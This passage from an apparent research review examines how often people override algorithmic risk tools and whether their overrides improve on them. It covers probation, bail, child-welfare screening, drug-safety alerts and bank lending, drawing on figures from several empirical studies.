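People whom officers moved up were arrested about as often as their original risk level implied, and far less often than people the tool itself had placed at the top level. Downward overrides looked better. The arrest rate was 6.5% for people moved from low/moderate to low and 10% for those moved from moderate to low/moderate. But these two groups had 82 people and about six arrests in total, too few to show that officers are good at spotting when the tool overestimates risk.

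Canadian studies of the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a widely used probation tool, have mostly found that overrides weaken its predictions. According to a review by Cohen and colleagues (2020), Wormith and colleagues (2012) found overrides for 35.1% of 1,905 people convicted of sex crimes and 15.1% of 24,245 people convicted of other crimes. Overall, officers raised the risk level for 14.9% of people and lowered it for 1.6%, and the tool predicted every measure of reoffending less well after these changes. A later study by the same researchers found that overrides also weakened predictions of general and violent reoffending among both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people.

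A study of the youth version found much higher override rates, 74% for young people with sex offences and 41.6% for the rest, and every override raised the risk level. The study covered only 388 people, but predictions were again less accurate after overrides.

In another Canadian sample of 3,646 people on probation or released from custody, Guay and Parent (2018) found that staff overrode only 6.5% of LS/CMI results, and 144 of the 237 overrides lowered the risk level. Correctional staff therefore don't always lean towards caution, even when they use the same tool. The overrides in this sample also made predictions worse, so excessive caution isn't the only problem. In Ohio, staff overrode 7% of results from a different youth tool, and the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant.

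Parole officers in Georgia often overrode their risk tool in both directions. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 parolees whose scores were just above or below a cut-off between supervision levels. Officers overrode the recommendation in 2,195 cases, or 26%. The paper is inconsistent about which direction was more common. Its summary table lists 1,254 harsher overrides and 941 more lenient ones, but its breakdown by recommended level adds up to the reverse. On either count, lenient overrides were far more common than in federal probation. The high overall rate is less surprising because these were borderline cases, in which a small disagreement is enough to change the supervision level.

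Some systems allow overrides in only one direction. Spain's VioGén, which police use to assess the risk of repeated violence against women by partners or former partners, is usually described as letting officers raise the computed risk level but not lower it. Under such a rule, every override is protective, whatever officers think of the tool.

The main rates are below. The New York rows count each direction separately, while the others combine them.

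| Place | Tool | Denominator | Override rate | Main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, violent felonies | Release Assessment | Recommendations for unconditional release | 70% | Protective |
| New York City, violent felonies | Release Assessment | Recommendations against it | 4% | Permissive |
| New York City, misdemeanours | Release Assessment | Recommendations for unconditional release | 17% | Protective |
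| New York City, misdemeanours | Release Assessment | Recommendations against it | 25% | Permissive |
| US federal probation | Post Conviction Risk Assessment | 259,571 people at first assessment | 10.6% | Protective (99%) |
| Canada, 2012 study | LS/CMI | 26,150 people | 16.5% | Protective (90%) |
| Canada, 2018 study | LS/CMI | 3,646 people | 6.5% | Permissive (61%) |
| Georgia parole | State risk score | 8,352 people near a cut-off | 26% | Mixed |

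### Why officers and judges override

Federal officers have to explain discretionary overrides in writing. Drug and alcohol problems were the most common reason in the 2020 study, cited in 25% of the overrides whose reasons the researchers could classify. More than half of the reasons involved factors that the tool already scores, such as substance abuse and criminal history. An officer who raises someone's risk level because of one of these factors counts it twice, unless the person's problem is much worse than the score reflects.

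Other reasons had little to do with risk. In about 9% of cases, officers cited location monitoring, which takes up a lot of their time. Moving a person up a level may be a sensible way to record this extra work, but in the data it looks like a bad prediction about crime.

In interviews, people give motives that they are less likely to put on a form. One pretrial officer Riley interviewed recommended against bail for people accused of child sex offences because of "the optics of the charge", while acknowledging that these defendants often had no record. Another was uneasy about a hypothetical first-time defendant charged with arson, because there was no history to go on, and would have added a supervised release plan to the tool's recommendation. After prosecutors made officers at one agency feel personally responsible for the tool's recommendations, the agency began printing a disclaimer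 on its reports that the recommendations were automatic and did not reflect its staff's opinions. But one officer thought that the tool gives the best results when staff apply it faithfully, so nobody should override it.

Judges described similar pressures in interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), which draws on interviews with 27 judges in four large urban courts. Many worried about releasing someone who would then hurt another person. Judges in one county had a name for the wish to avoid decisions that would put them in the local newspaper. They described no comparable scrutiny for detaining someone who would have behaved well, which is the same imbalance in blame as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

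The judges also used scores to protect themselves. One admitted citing a favourable score to justify a release that a victim opposed. In hearings that Esthappan observed, judges often opened by saying that a validated tool guided their decisions, then said "despite the risk score" when they wanted to depart from it. A score can therefore make a release easier to defend while doing little to discourage detention.

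Judges also overrode scores because of the details of a case. One described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, whose high score came from a long criminal record. She thought the score overstated the risk and rejected the strict conditions that pretrial staff had recommended. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score because he had used a gun with an extended magazine. Her court's tool did not take weapons into account, so she was using information the score left out, but the study does not show whether the man's use of the gun made him more likely to miss court or be arrested again.

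Following a recommendation can involve just as little thought. One judge described arriving in court unprepared, opening a file and going straight to the score because there was no time to read the rest. A decision that followed the score would still appear in the records as agreement with the tool.

### Was the override right?

A judge who jails a defendant with a perfect score may have misjudged the risk, or may have been trying to prevent something the tool doesn't measure. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the omitted payoff problem, meaning that researchers cannot treat a decision as the judge's prediction because it can reflect other aims. In sentencing, for example, judges also consider punishment and deterrence. The problem is smaller in bail cases where the law lets judges consider only the outcome the tool predicts,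 but New York shows that they may have other aims even then.

Probation records avoid the usual problem of missing outcomes, because people under supervision can reoffend whatever their supervision level. But an override changes how officers treat them. In the 2016 federal study, officers made 3.1 contacts a month with or about each low-risk person they had moved to the highest level, compared with 1.1 for other low-risk people. Of all low-risk people with overrides, 55% received treatment under contracts held by the probation office, compared with 10% of those without overrides. If few of the people with overrides were arrested, they may never have been dangerous, or the extra attention may have worked.

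In the 2020 study, Cohen and colleagues reject the second explanation, pointing out that the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. This argument fails because both figures describe the same 27,480 people and so had to be equal. The arrest rates in the 2016 study support their conclusion better. If officers had been right that the low-risk people they moved to the highest risk level belonged there, supervision would have had to cut their arrest rate from about 32% to 4%. It would also have had to bring each of the other groups down to almost exactly the rate for its original level, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Most of the upward overrides were probably mistaken as predictions, although the extra supervision may still have prevented some arrests.

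In the federal study, low arrest rates after upward overrides counted as evidence against the officers, but Assamidanov and Powell interpret a similar pattern in Georgia as evidence in the officers' favour. After statistical adjustments, parolees whose officers moved them to stricter supervision were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested within three years than those whose officers followed the tool. Lenient overrides showed no clear difference. The researchers conclude that officers had identified people who would benefit from closer supervision, and could relax it for others without causing more crime.

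According to the Georgia paper, the state assigned parole officers at random, which could have helped to settle the question. But the paper's main analysis compares parolees with and without overrides, and the officers chose who got one. Parolees moved up to a higher risk level had more violent convictions, which is why the researchers expected them to reoffend more. They were also slightly older and had fewer past drug arrests (an average of 1.26, compared with 1.89 for people whose officers followed the tool), so they may have been less likely to be arrested anyway. A stronger test would compare the full caseloads of officers who often override with those of officers who rarely do. Random assignment would make the two groups of parolees similar, so a difference in arrests would be easier to attribute to the officers' decisions.

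## Records from child-welfare hotlines, clinics and banks

Judges and probation officers mostly override risk tools towards caution, but the records of child-welfare screeners, doctors and loan officers contain many more overrides in the permissive direction. This is partly because their tools often work as warnings, and people usually override a warning by going ahead anyway.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

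Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it. The other reports mostly concern neglect, and staff decide whether to investigate them ("screen in") or close them without an investigation ("screen out"). These discretionary reports made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). In August 2016, the county began giving staff a risk score to help them decide.

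The tool uses county records about everyone in the household, including earlier child-welfare reports, court cases and time in jail. For each child, it estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. It reports this as a score from 1 to 20, and staff see only the highest score in the household. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that prediction because it meant a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained in a 2024 review of research.

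The score leads to a recommendation only near the ends of the scale. If it is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, staff see the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. If it is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, they see "low-risk protocol", and the default is not to investigate. In all other cases staff see only the number, so there is no recommendation to override.

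Suppose a teacher reports that three siblings often come to school hungry, and the tool scores them at 11, 14 and 19. The 19 triggers the high-risk default, which is to investigate. The screener learns from the teacher that a grandmother has just moved in and taken over the cooking, and recommends closing the report. If the supervisor agrees, closing it is a permissive override. If the highest score had been 10 and the youngest child had been eight, the default would have been to close the report, and investigating anyway would have been a protective override.

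*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) reports that the county's staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to screen out a high-risk case, but not to screen in a low-risk one. The rule adds a step only for overrides in the lenient direction, which makes sense if the county thinks its staff are too ready to leave high-risk families alone.

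### Override rates in Allegheny County

From December 2016 to November 2018, staff agreed with 61% of the automatic recommendations to investigate and overrode about 39%. All of these overrides were permissive, because the county had not yet introduced the low-risk default.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found a similar rate after leaving out reports in which staff had no choice, such as those about families already under investigation. Between December 2016 and July 2018, staff investigated 63% of 1,494 flagged reports and overrode the other 37%. An earlier study, cited in the county's 2024 review, found that supervisors overrode about a quarter. Different periods and exclusions may explain the gap. A software fault also caused some scores to be miscalculated until February 2019, so some of these overrides may have corrected for wrong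 scores.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) give later figures in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*. They compared reports from October 2019 onwards, when the county widened the low-risk default, with reports from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool existed. They scored the earlier reports retrospectively.

| Tool's category | Default from October 2019 | Investigated, before the tool | Investigated, from October 2019 |
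|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | Do not investigate | 31% | 19% |
| Low | None | 36% | 27% |
| Medium | None | 47% | 40% |
| High | None | 52% | 53% |
| High-risk protocol | Investigate | 51% | 82% |

Staff overrode 18% of 5,113 high-risk defaults and 19% of 1,741 low-risk ones. Because the high-risk group was about three times as large, permissive overrides outnumbered protective ones by 928 to 339. Staff sent 4,524 of these cases to investigation, compared with the 5,113 that the defaults alone would have sent. Federal probation officers, by contrast, made about 99% of their overrides in the protective direction.

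The apparent fall from 39% to 18% probably overstates how far staff came to accept the high-risk default. The later figures count each child separately, so a family with four children counts four times. They also include new reports about families who already had an open case, which made up 15% of the total. Since July 2019, county policy has been to investigate nearly all of these reports, whatever the score. If staff investigated all of them and half were high-risk, the override rate among the remaining high-risk cases would be about 26%. If all of them were high-risk, the rate would be 45%, which is higher than the original 39%.

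The default seems to have changed what staff do. Before the tool, they investigated about half of the cases in each of the top two categories. Afterwards they investigated 53% in the category without a default and 82% in the one with it. Some of that increase also reflects the policy on open cases, because before September 2017 the county usually screened out new reports about those families. But after adjusting for open cases and other characteristics, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince still found that investigations rose in the high-risk protocol group and fell in the other four.

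It is harder to say how often staff would have disagreed with the tool if they had never seen it. In the table, staff before the tool left 49% of the highest-risk cases uninvestigated and investigated 31% of the lowest-risk cases. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* gives 27% and 48%, respectively, for the period before August 2016. The 39% override rate would suggest that the tool made staff more lenient with high-risk families if the baseline were 27%, but stricter if it were 49%. The two analyses used different versions of the score or different sets of reports, so neither baseline is fully comparable with the override rate.

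### What screeners say about the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, which are better evidence of their thinking than reasons written afterwards. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When their decision differed from the score, they attributed the difference to the algorithm giving too much weight to a family's history and to particular risk factors, and lacking information about context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score. However, they showed no resistance to algorithms on principle, and seem to have treated the score like a colleague's opinion, which they were free to accept or reject.

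Those explanations could be right or wrong in any given case. The tool was built to weigh a family's history, so staff who discount that history because the current allegation sounds mild may be making the mistake Dawes described, of treating a common fact as special. But the caller's account is private information that the tool doesn't have, since it works from administrative records. Observations and interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, summarised in the county's 2024 review, suggest that Allegheny's screeners use the details of an allegation to build a causal story about the family, then rely on the score or overrule it depending on whether it fits that story.

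The same interviews show that screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different data to find out. A screener who does not know which data the tool uses can easily count a fact twice. Some screeners also felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

Hiding the number in flagged cases also stops staff from distinguishing between scores that get the same recommendation, as New York judges do. By contrast, the tool in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, showed workers a score for every child in the report, with a chart of how often children at each score later entered foster care. It isn't clear that Allegheny's supervisors would use the extra detail. Cheng and Chouldechova found that in the years when staff still saw the number, a higher score had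 no clear association with the decision once a report had passed the cut-off, after they accounted for the report's other features.

### Experience

Cheng and Chouldechova also looked at whether experienced screeners use the score differently, using 28,736 reports handled by 76 screeners. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 after. The 16 junior screeners had each handled at least 300, all after it arrived. The other 49 were mostly temporary.

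Senior screeners investigated more often than junior ones at almost every score, and their decisions were less strongly associated with the score. When the allegations, family characteristics, supervisor and month were the same, each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones. The gap was therefore widest at low scores. The researchers estimate that junior screeners were about 8 percentage points less likely than senior ones to investigate a report scoring 5, but only about 4 percentage points less likely to investigate one scoring 18.

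So the senior screeners departed from the score mainly by investigating families it rated as low risk. They may have learned to notice dangers that the records miss, or they may have picked up cautious habits. The study has no reliable measure of actual maltreatment, so it cannot separate these explanations. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff. The two groups' cases had nearly equal average scores, 13.3 and 13.0, but they could still have differed in complexity that the score doesn't capture. The junior screeners had also never done the job without a score, so years of service were not the only difference between the groups.

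### Race

In New York's bail courts, overrides created a racial gap that the recommendations did not have. In Allegheny, the evidence suggests that overrides narrowed the racial gap, although this depends on what one compares the staff's decisions with.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the tool on its own would have recommended investigating nearly a third of cases involving Black children and under 21% of those involving white children, and that workers reduced the disparity, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, a news digest for people who work in criminal justice. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide without people. That's a fair point about policy, but judging overrides still requires comparing them with what the tool alone would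 have recommended.

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compare staff who had the tool with staff who did not. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 5.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children with the same score and similar allegations. The tool cut that gap by 2.7 points, or 46%. In the top tenth of scores, the gap fell from 10.6 points to 1.8, apparently because staff investigated more of the high-scoring white families once they had a default. Two of the three researchers disclose that they helped to build the tool under contract with the county, though the county did not commission this analysis.

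These two results are compatible, because staff using the tool can produce a smaller gap than either the tool alone or staff alone.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who evaluated the tool independently of its designers, also found that the racial gap narrowed, from 5.0 percentage points before the tool to 3.4 afterwards, after adjusting for differences in the cases. Without that adjustment, the gap roughly doubled, from about 7 points to 13. Staff investigated 49% of cases involving Black children and 42% of those involving white children before the tool, and 57% and 43% afterwards. The adjusted gap measures how differently staff treat similar cases. The unadjusted gap, which is the one Black families experience, also reflects which families people report and how the tool scores them.

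Cheng and Chouldechova found something similar within a single period. In 2019, after the county had fixed the software fault, reports about Black children were 5.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children with the same score. The difference shrank to less than one point and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the allegations, the family and the supervisor. This suggests that screeners were not reacting to race directly, though the allegations themselves could still have been biased. Because nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group, a smaller gap is not necessarily more accurate.

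### Structured Decision Making

Most American child-welfare agencies have no predictive model. About two-thirds of states use some version of Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of questionnaires that caseworkers fill in by hand. They complete its family risk assessment at the end of an investigation, when the agency decides whether to keep working with the family. In California's version, the worker can raise the resulting risk level by one step but not lower it. Certain facts, such as an earlier death of a child through the parents' actions, also move a family there to the top level by policy.

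The permissive override rate is therefore zero, compared with 39% for Allegheny's early flags, but as with Spain's VioGén, this reflects the rule, not the workers' opinion of the tool. According to the county's 2024 review, questionnaires of this kind contain subjective items, and workers are prone to make errors when completing them. A worker who thinks a family's level is too high can reconsider a borderline answer without an override appearing in the file, much as Virginia's pretrial officers do with employment and drug use. Allegheny's staff have less room to do this because their tool takes most of its facts from the county's databases.

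Letting workers override a high risk rating would arguably be more useful under SDM than in Allegheny. A California study compared SDM's risk assessment with a predictive model similar to Allegheny's. Of the families in SDM's highest risk group, 50% later had a child placed in foster care, compared with 75% of an equally large group that the model identified. The study isn't disinterested, because one of the model's developers led it and the county's review reports the result. But if SDM does wrongly put more families in its highest group, its workers have more overestimates to correct and no formal way to correct them.

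### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and may display an alert, for instance that the patient is allergic to the drug or already takes another that interacts with it. Such an alert is a weaker rule than a score that sets a default decision. Allegheny's high-risk default is based on an estimate that combines hundreds of facts, and it stands unless somebody reverses it. A drug alert usually responds to one or two facts and leaves the order in place, and the doctor can often dismiss it with a click or a short reason chosen from a list.

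When a doctor orders a drug despite an alert, that is a permissive override. Doctors also decide against drugs for which the software showed no alert, but no system logs those decisions as overrides. Override data from drug alerts therefore include only permissive overrides and can't show whether doctors are more or less cautious than the software overall.

Clinicians have long overridden drug safety alerts at high rates. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In *Overrides of Medication Alerts in Ambulatory Care* (2009), Isaac, Weissman and colleagues studied 2,872 clinicians in three American states, who accepted only 9% of drug interaction alerts and 23% of allergy alerts. The severity of the interaction made little difference, as clinicians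 accepted 10% of the most serious interaction alerts and 7% of the least serious.

A doctor may override most alerts because of carelessness or because the alerts are bad. To find out which, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, had reviewers judge whether each override in a sample was appropriate. Clinicians had overridden 53% of 157,483 alerts, and the reviewers judged about 53% of the sampled overrides appropriate. That share varied enormously between types of alert.

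| Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | about 6 |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | about 69 |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at the same high rate. Most of the allergy alerts they overrode deserved to be dismissed, but reviewers judged most of the kidney-function overrides to be mistakes. A hospital therefore can't tell from override rates alone whether it needs better alerts or better decisions by clinicians.

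The same research group found a similar pattern among hospital inpatients in a 2018 study. Clinicians overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate across all the types they examined, but the share was 98% for duplicate drugs and 2% for kidney function. In intensive care, where staff watch patients more closely, reviewers in another 2018 study judged 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. In all of these studies, "appropriate" means that a reviewer agreed with the decision based on the patient's record and a set of criteria. That is better than no check, but the reviewer could also be wrong and does not know everything the doctor knew at the bedside.

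Researchers usually blame the high override rates on alert fatigue, meaning that people who see too many alerts stop paying attention to them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested possible causes of this fatigue in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*. Among 112 primary-care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a visit, and it fell further when more of the reminders were repeats. The researchers found no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, or that a heavy workload mattered in itself. The problem seems to be too many alerts on a given day, particularly alerts that the doctor has already considered and rejected for the same patient. Repeats also inflate the override rate directly, since one considered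 decision to keep a patient on a drug can produce a dozen recorded overrides.

Machine-learning warnings are closer to the risk scores used in courts, because they combine many facts into a prediction. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, one of the better documented, looks for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) followed its use in five hospitals over two years. Doctors and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. They did not confirm the other 62%, which is not far from the rates for drug alerts.

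These may not all count as overrides. Doctors are asked whether the patient has sepsis, and one who answers no may still respond cautiously by ordering tests or checking the patient more often. Nobody evaluated another 11% of alerts, and a clinician who never looked at an alert did not decide to depart from it. Counting those alerts would raise the rate to 66%. A high rejection rate is also partly the designers' choice, because a system designed to catch most cases of sepsis early has to raise many false alarms for clinicians to dismiss.

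### High-side and low-side overrides in banks

Banks have long counted overrides in each direction separately. A lender sets a cut-off on its credit score, and applicants above it pass. If the lender refuses an applicant who passes, that is a high-side override, which is protective. If it accepts one who fails, that is a low-side override, which is permissive.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 applicants pass and 300 fail. If loan officers refuse 35 of those who pass and accept 30 of those who fail, the high-side rate is 5% and the low-side rate is 10%. The bank makes 695 loans, of which 30, or about 4%, are low-side overrides. That last figure measures how much of the bank's lending rests on its officers' judgment, and it is usually much lower than the low-side rate.

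The best-known research figure is of this last kind. An early version of Puri, Rocholl and Steffen's study of consumer lending at German savings banks found that over 16% of accepted loans were overrides, mostly based on soft information. Soft information is what an officer learns from talking to customers or knowing them for years, and it is hard to quantify. These were all low-side overrides, because the figure counts only accepted loans, and the low-side rate could have been much higher than 16%. In the invented bank above, officers would have to accept 127 of the 300 failed applicants, or 42%, before overrides made up 16% of its loans. At a bank where more applicants failed, the same share would mean a lower rate.

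The later version, *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012), reports that officers use their discretion most for existing customers of middling credit quality. One would expect a score to be least decisive, and an officer to know the most, in these cases. Officers rely mainly on soft information for people with no credit history, many of them young, and mainly on hard information, such as heavy use of a credit line, for people who have a history.

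Soft information is a stronger reason for discretion than hard information, because the bank could add hard information to the score, and probably should if officers often cite the same fact. The researchers found no evidence that loans approved at an officer's discretion performed differently from other loans. If the score was sound, applicants who failed it should have defaulted more often, so this result reflects well on the overrides. It doesn't apply to high-side overrides, because refused loans have no repayment outcomes to measure. Lending experiments can partly get around this problem.

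Officers can also exercise discretion without overriding the decision to lend. In business lending, *Rules versus discretion in loan rate setting* (2011) found that lenders used discretion widely in pricing loans, but only a little in deciding whether to grant them. A lender who doubts a firm that passes can approve the loan at a higher interest rate, and the override report will show agreement with the score. Discretion mattered most for small, unsecured loans to small firms that little is known about, which fits the idea that officers fill gaps in the data. But it also mattered more when the lender was far from the firm, and in large markets with few competing lenders. Distance should make soft information harder to collect, so some of this discretion may be lenders charging more where they can.

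In model-risk guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. They added that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, often means that the model needs revising. This is more sensible than Virginia's 15% limit on overrides by pretrial officers, which applies whether or not the overrides are right.

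A bank's risk managers break override counts down by direction, branch, officer and stated reason, then compare the default rate of low-side overrides with that of ordinary loans close to the cut-off. If one branch has twice the low-side rate of the others and more of those loans default, managers may restrict who can approve them. If low-side overrides perform well at every branch, the cut-off may be too strict. High-side overrides are harder to monitor because a refused loan can't default, so managers have to rely on the reasons that officers record.

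Overrides can also conceal discrimination, because an officer who makes exceptions for some customers may not make them for others in the same position. American fair-lending examination procedures from 2009 listed a relatively high percentage of overrides and a lack of clear guidance on when to make them as warning signs for examiners. An examiner can compare applicants just below the cut-off to see who got an exception, but needs a record of everyone who failed, including those for whom no officer considered an exception.

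## Tests of whether overrides beat the rule

Counts of overrides show how often people depart from a rule, but judging whether they were right to do so requires an estimate of what would have happened if they had followed it. Researchers have obtained such estimates from the near-random assignment of judges to cases, from randomised trials and from a software fault that produced wrong scores. In most of these tests, though not all, the overrides did not beat the rule.

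### Comparing judges with the algorithm

The most thorough test is the bail study by Angelova and colleagues. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime. It recommends detention for everyone with a 6 for new crime, about 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of those defendants and detained 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode the tool in 18% of cases.

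These overrides changed which defendants were released before trial but hardly changed how many. The tool recommended release in about 84% of cases, and 83% of defendants were released.

The researchers test how good those swaps were. They take the misconduct rate among the people a judge released, counting a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. They subtract the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A positive result means the judge did worse than the algorithm.

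Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 commit misconduct (17.5%). The algorithm would also have released 80, but 10 of them would have been people the judge detained. Of the 70 people both would release, 9 commit misconduct, so the 10 whom only the judge released account for the other 5. If 3 of the 10 whom only the algorithm would have released had committed misconduct, the algorithm's total would be 12 out of 80 (15%), and the judge did 2.5 percentage points worse. If 7 of them had, she did 2.5 points better. The comparison depends on how many of those 10 would have committed misconduct, which nobody can observe because they were in jail.

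The missing number comes from other judges' cases. The court's shift system assigns judges to defendants almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. The calculation has four steps.

1. Take everyone with a score below some cut-off, such as all the defendants the tool recommends releasing.
2. For each judge, work out what share of that group the judge released and what share of those released committed misconduct.
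3. Draw a straight line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released the whole group would leave no outcomes missing, so the line at that point gives an estimate for everyone in it.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, join up the estimates, and read off the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate.

The line requires little extrapolation because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. The estimate is 13.8% for the group the tool recommends releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

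In their 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues found that the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. They repeat the 90% and 10% figures in the abstract of the journal version (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025), where they also report that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

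The comparison with random release is the least certain of these results. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share of judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The 90% figure has a standard error of 6 points and changed little when the researchers varied their method. In one version, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, and at least 87% of judges still did worse.

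The estimates also imply, oddly, that releasing everybody would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. Total misconduct would still rise, from about 13 to about 15 people per 100 defendants, because more people would be free. Taken literally, these figures mean that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released, well below the rate among those the judges released. The margin of error is wide enough that the two groups may have been equally risky, but even that would be a poor result for judges who were trying to detain the most dangerous sixth of defendants.

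The judges usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there. The report included some facts that the tool ignores, such as homelessness, the details of the charge and warnings from pretrial staff. Because the researchers had the same reports, they could see most of what the judges saw. But a judge who asks the defendant no questions has little chance to learn anything new, so judges in courts with fuller hearings might do better.

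### What the better judges did differently

Some judges were consistently better than others. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for noise. Experience, party, race, gender, having a law degree and how often a judge overrode the tool did not predict who did well. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers tested several characteristics, so one could easily appear to matter by chance.

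This part of the study generously counted a judge as high-skill unless there was at least 90% certainty that the judge did worse than the algorithm. Even so, the high-skill group beat the algorithm by 1.5 points on average, while the low-skill group did 3.5 points worse.

High-skill and low-skill judges used the tool's inputs in nearly the same way, overriding it at similar rates, at similar scores and for people with similar records. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those inputs, then estimated how each group would have done if it had always followed its usual pattern. The two patterns performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. High-skill judges did better than their pattern, which suggests they got something useful from private information. Low-skill judges did worse than their pattern, and only about 1 point of their 3.5-point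 deficit came from predictable use of the facts in the report. Most of the rest looks like inconsistency.

Low-skill judges were especially reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong indicator of risk. They were more willing than high-skill judges to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, even though both predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race, than low-skill judges did.

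Low-skill judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they lowered their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges barely changed theirs. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the case provided almost no information about the next one. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. Most of the extra detentions were protective overrides of people the tool recommended releasing, and the misconduct rate hardly changed.

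The high-skill judges may not have been better at predicting misconduct. They set money bail about 10 percentage points less often than low-skill judges with similar defendants. They ordered supervision 13 points more often, drug or alcohol conditions 9 points more often and no-contact orders 7 points more often. If these conditions prevent misconduct, a judge who uses them well will have a low misconduct rate even if she is no better than her colleagues at telling who is dangerous. The public gains either way, but only better prediction would show that judges can spot the cases a tool gets wrong.

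### Whether judges pursue only the legal aim

The measure treats misconduct as the only thing that matters. That fits the law in this city, which lets judges consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. But a judge who is pursuing other aims could be mistaken for an unskilled one.

Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. At least 74% did worse within each group defined by race, age, education or severity of the charge. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release between defendants of equal risk, so low-skill judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness.

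These checks don't account for a judge who is mainly afraid of one terrible case. The researchers estimated social costs using the lowest figure available for each category of crime, so a violent crime counted as an assault rather than a murder. A judge who would detain dozens of people to avoid one murder, or one front-page story, would still look like a bad predictor.

Bail judges respond to this kind of pressure. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before a competitive partisan election. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. A judge whose standard changes before an election will treat similar defendants differently, and in the equal-release-rate comparison this looks the same as judging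 risk badly.

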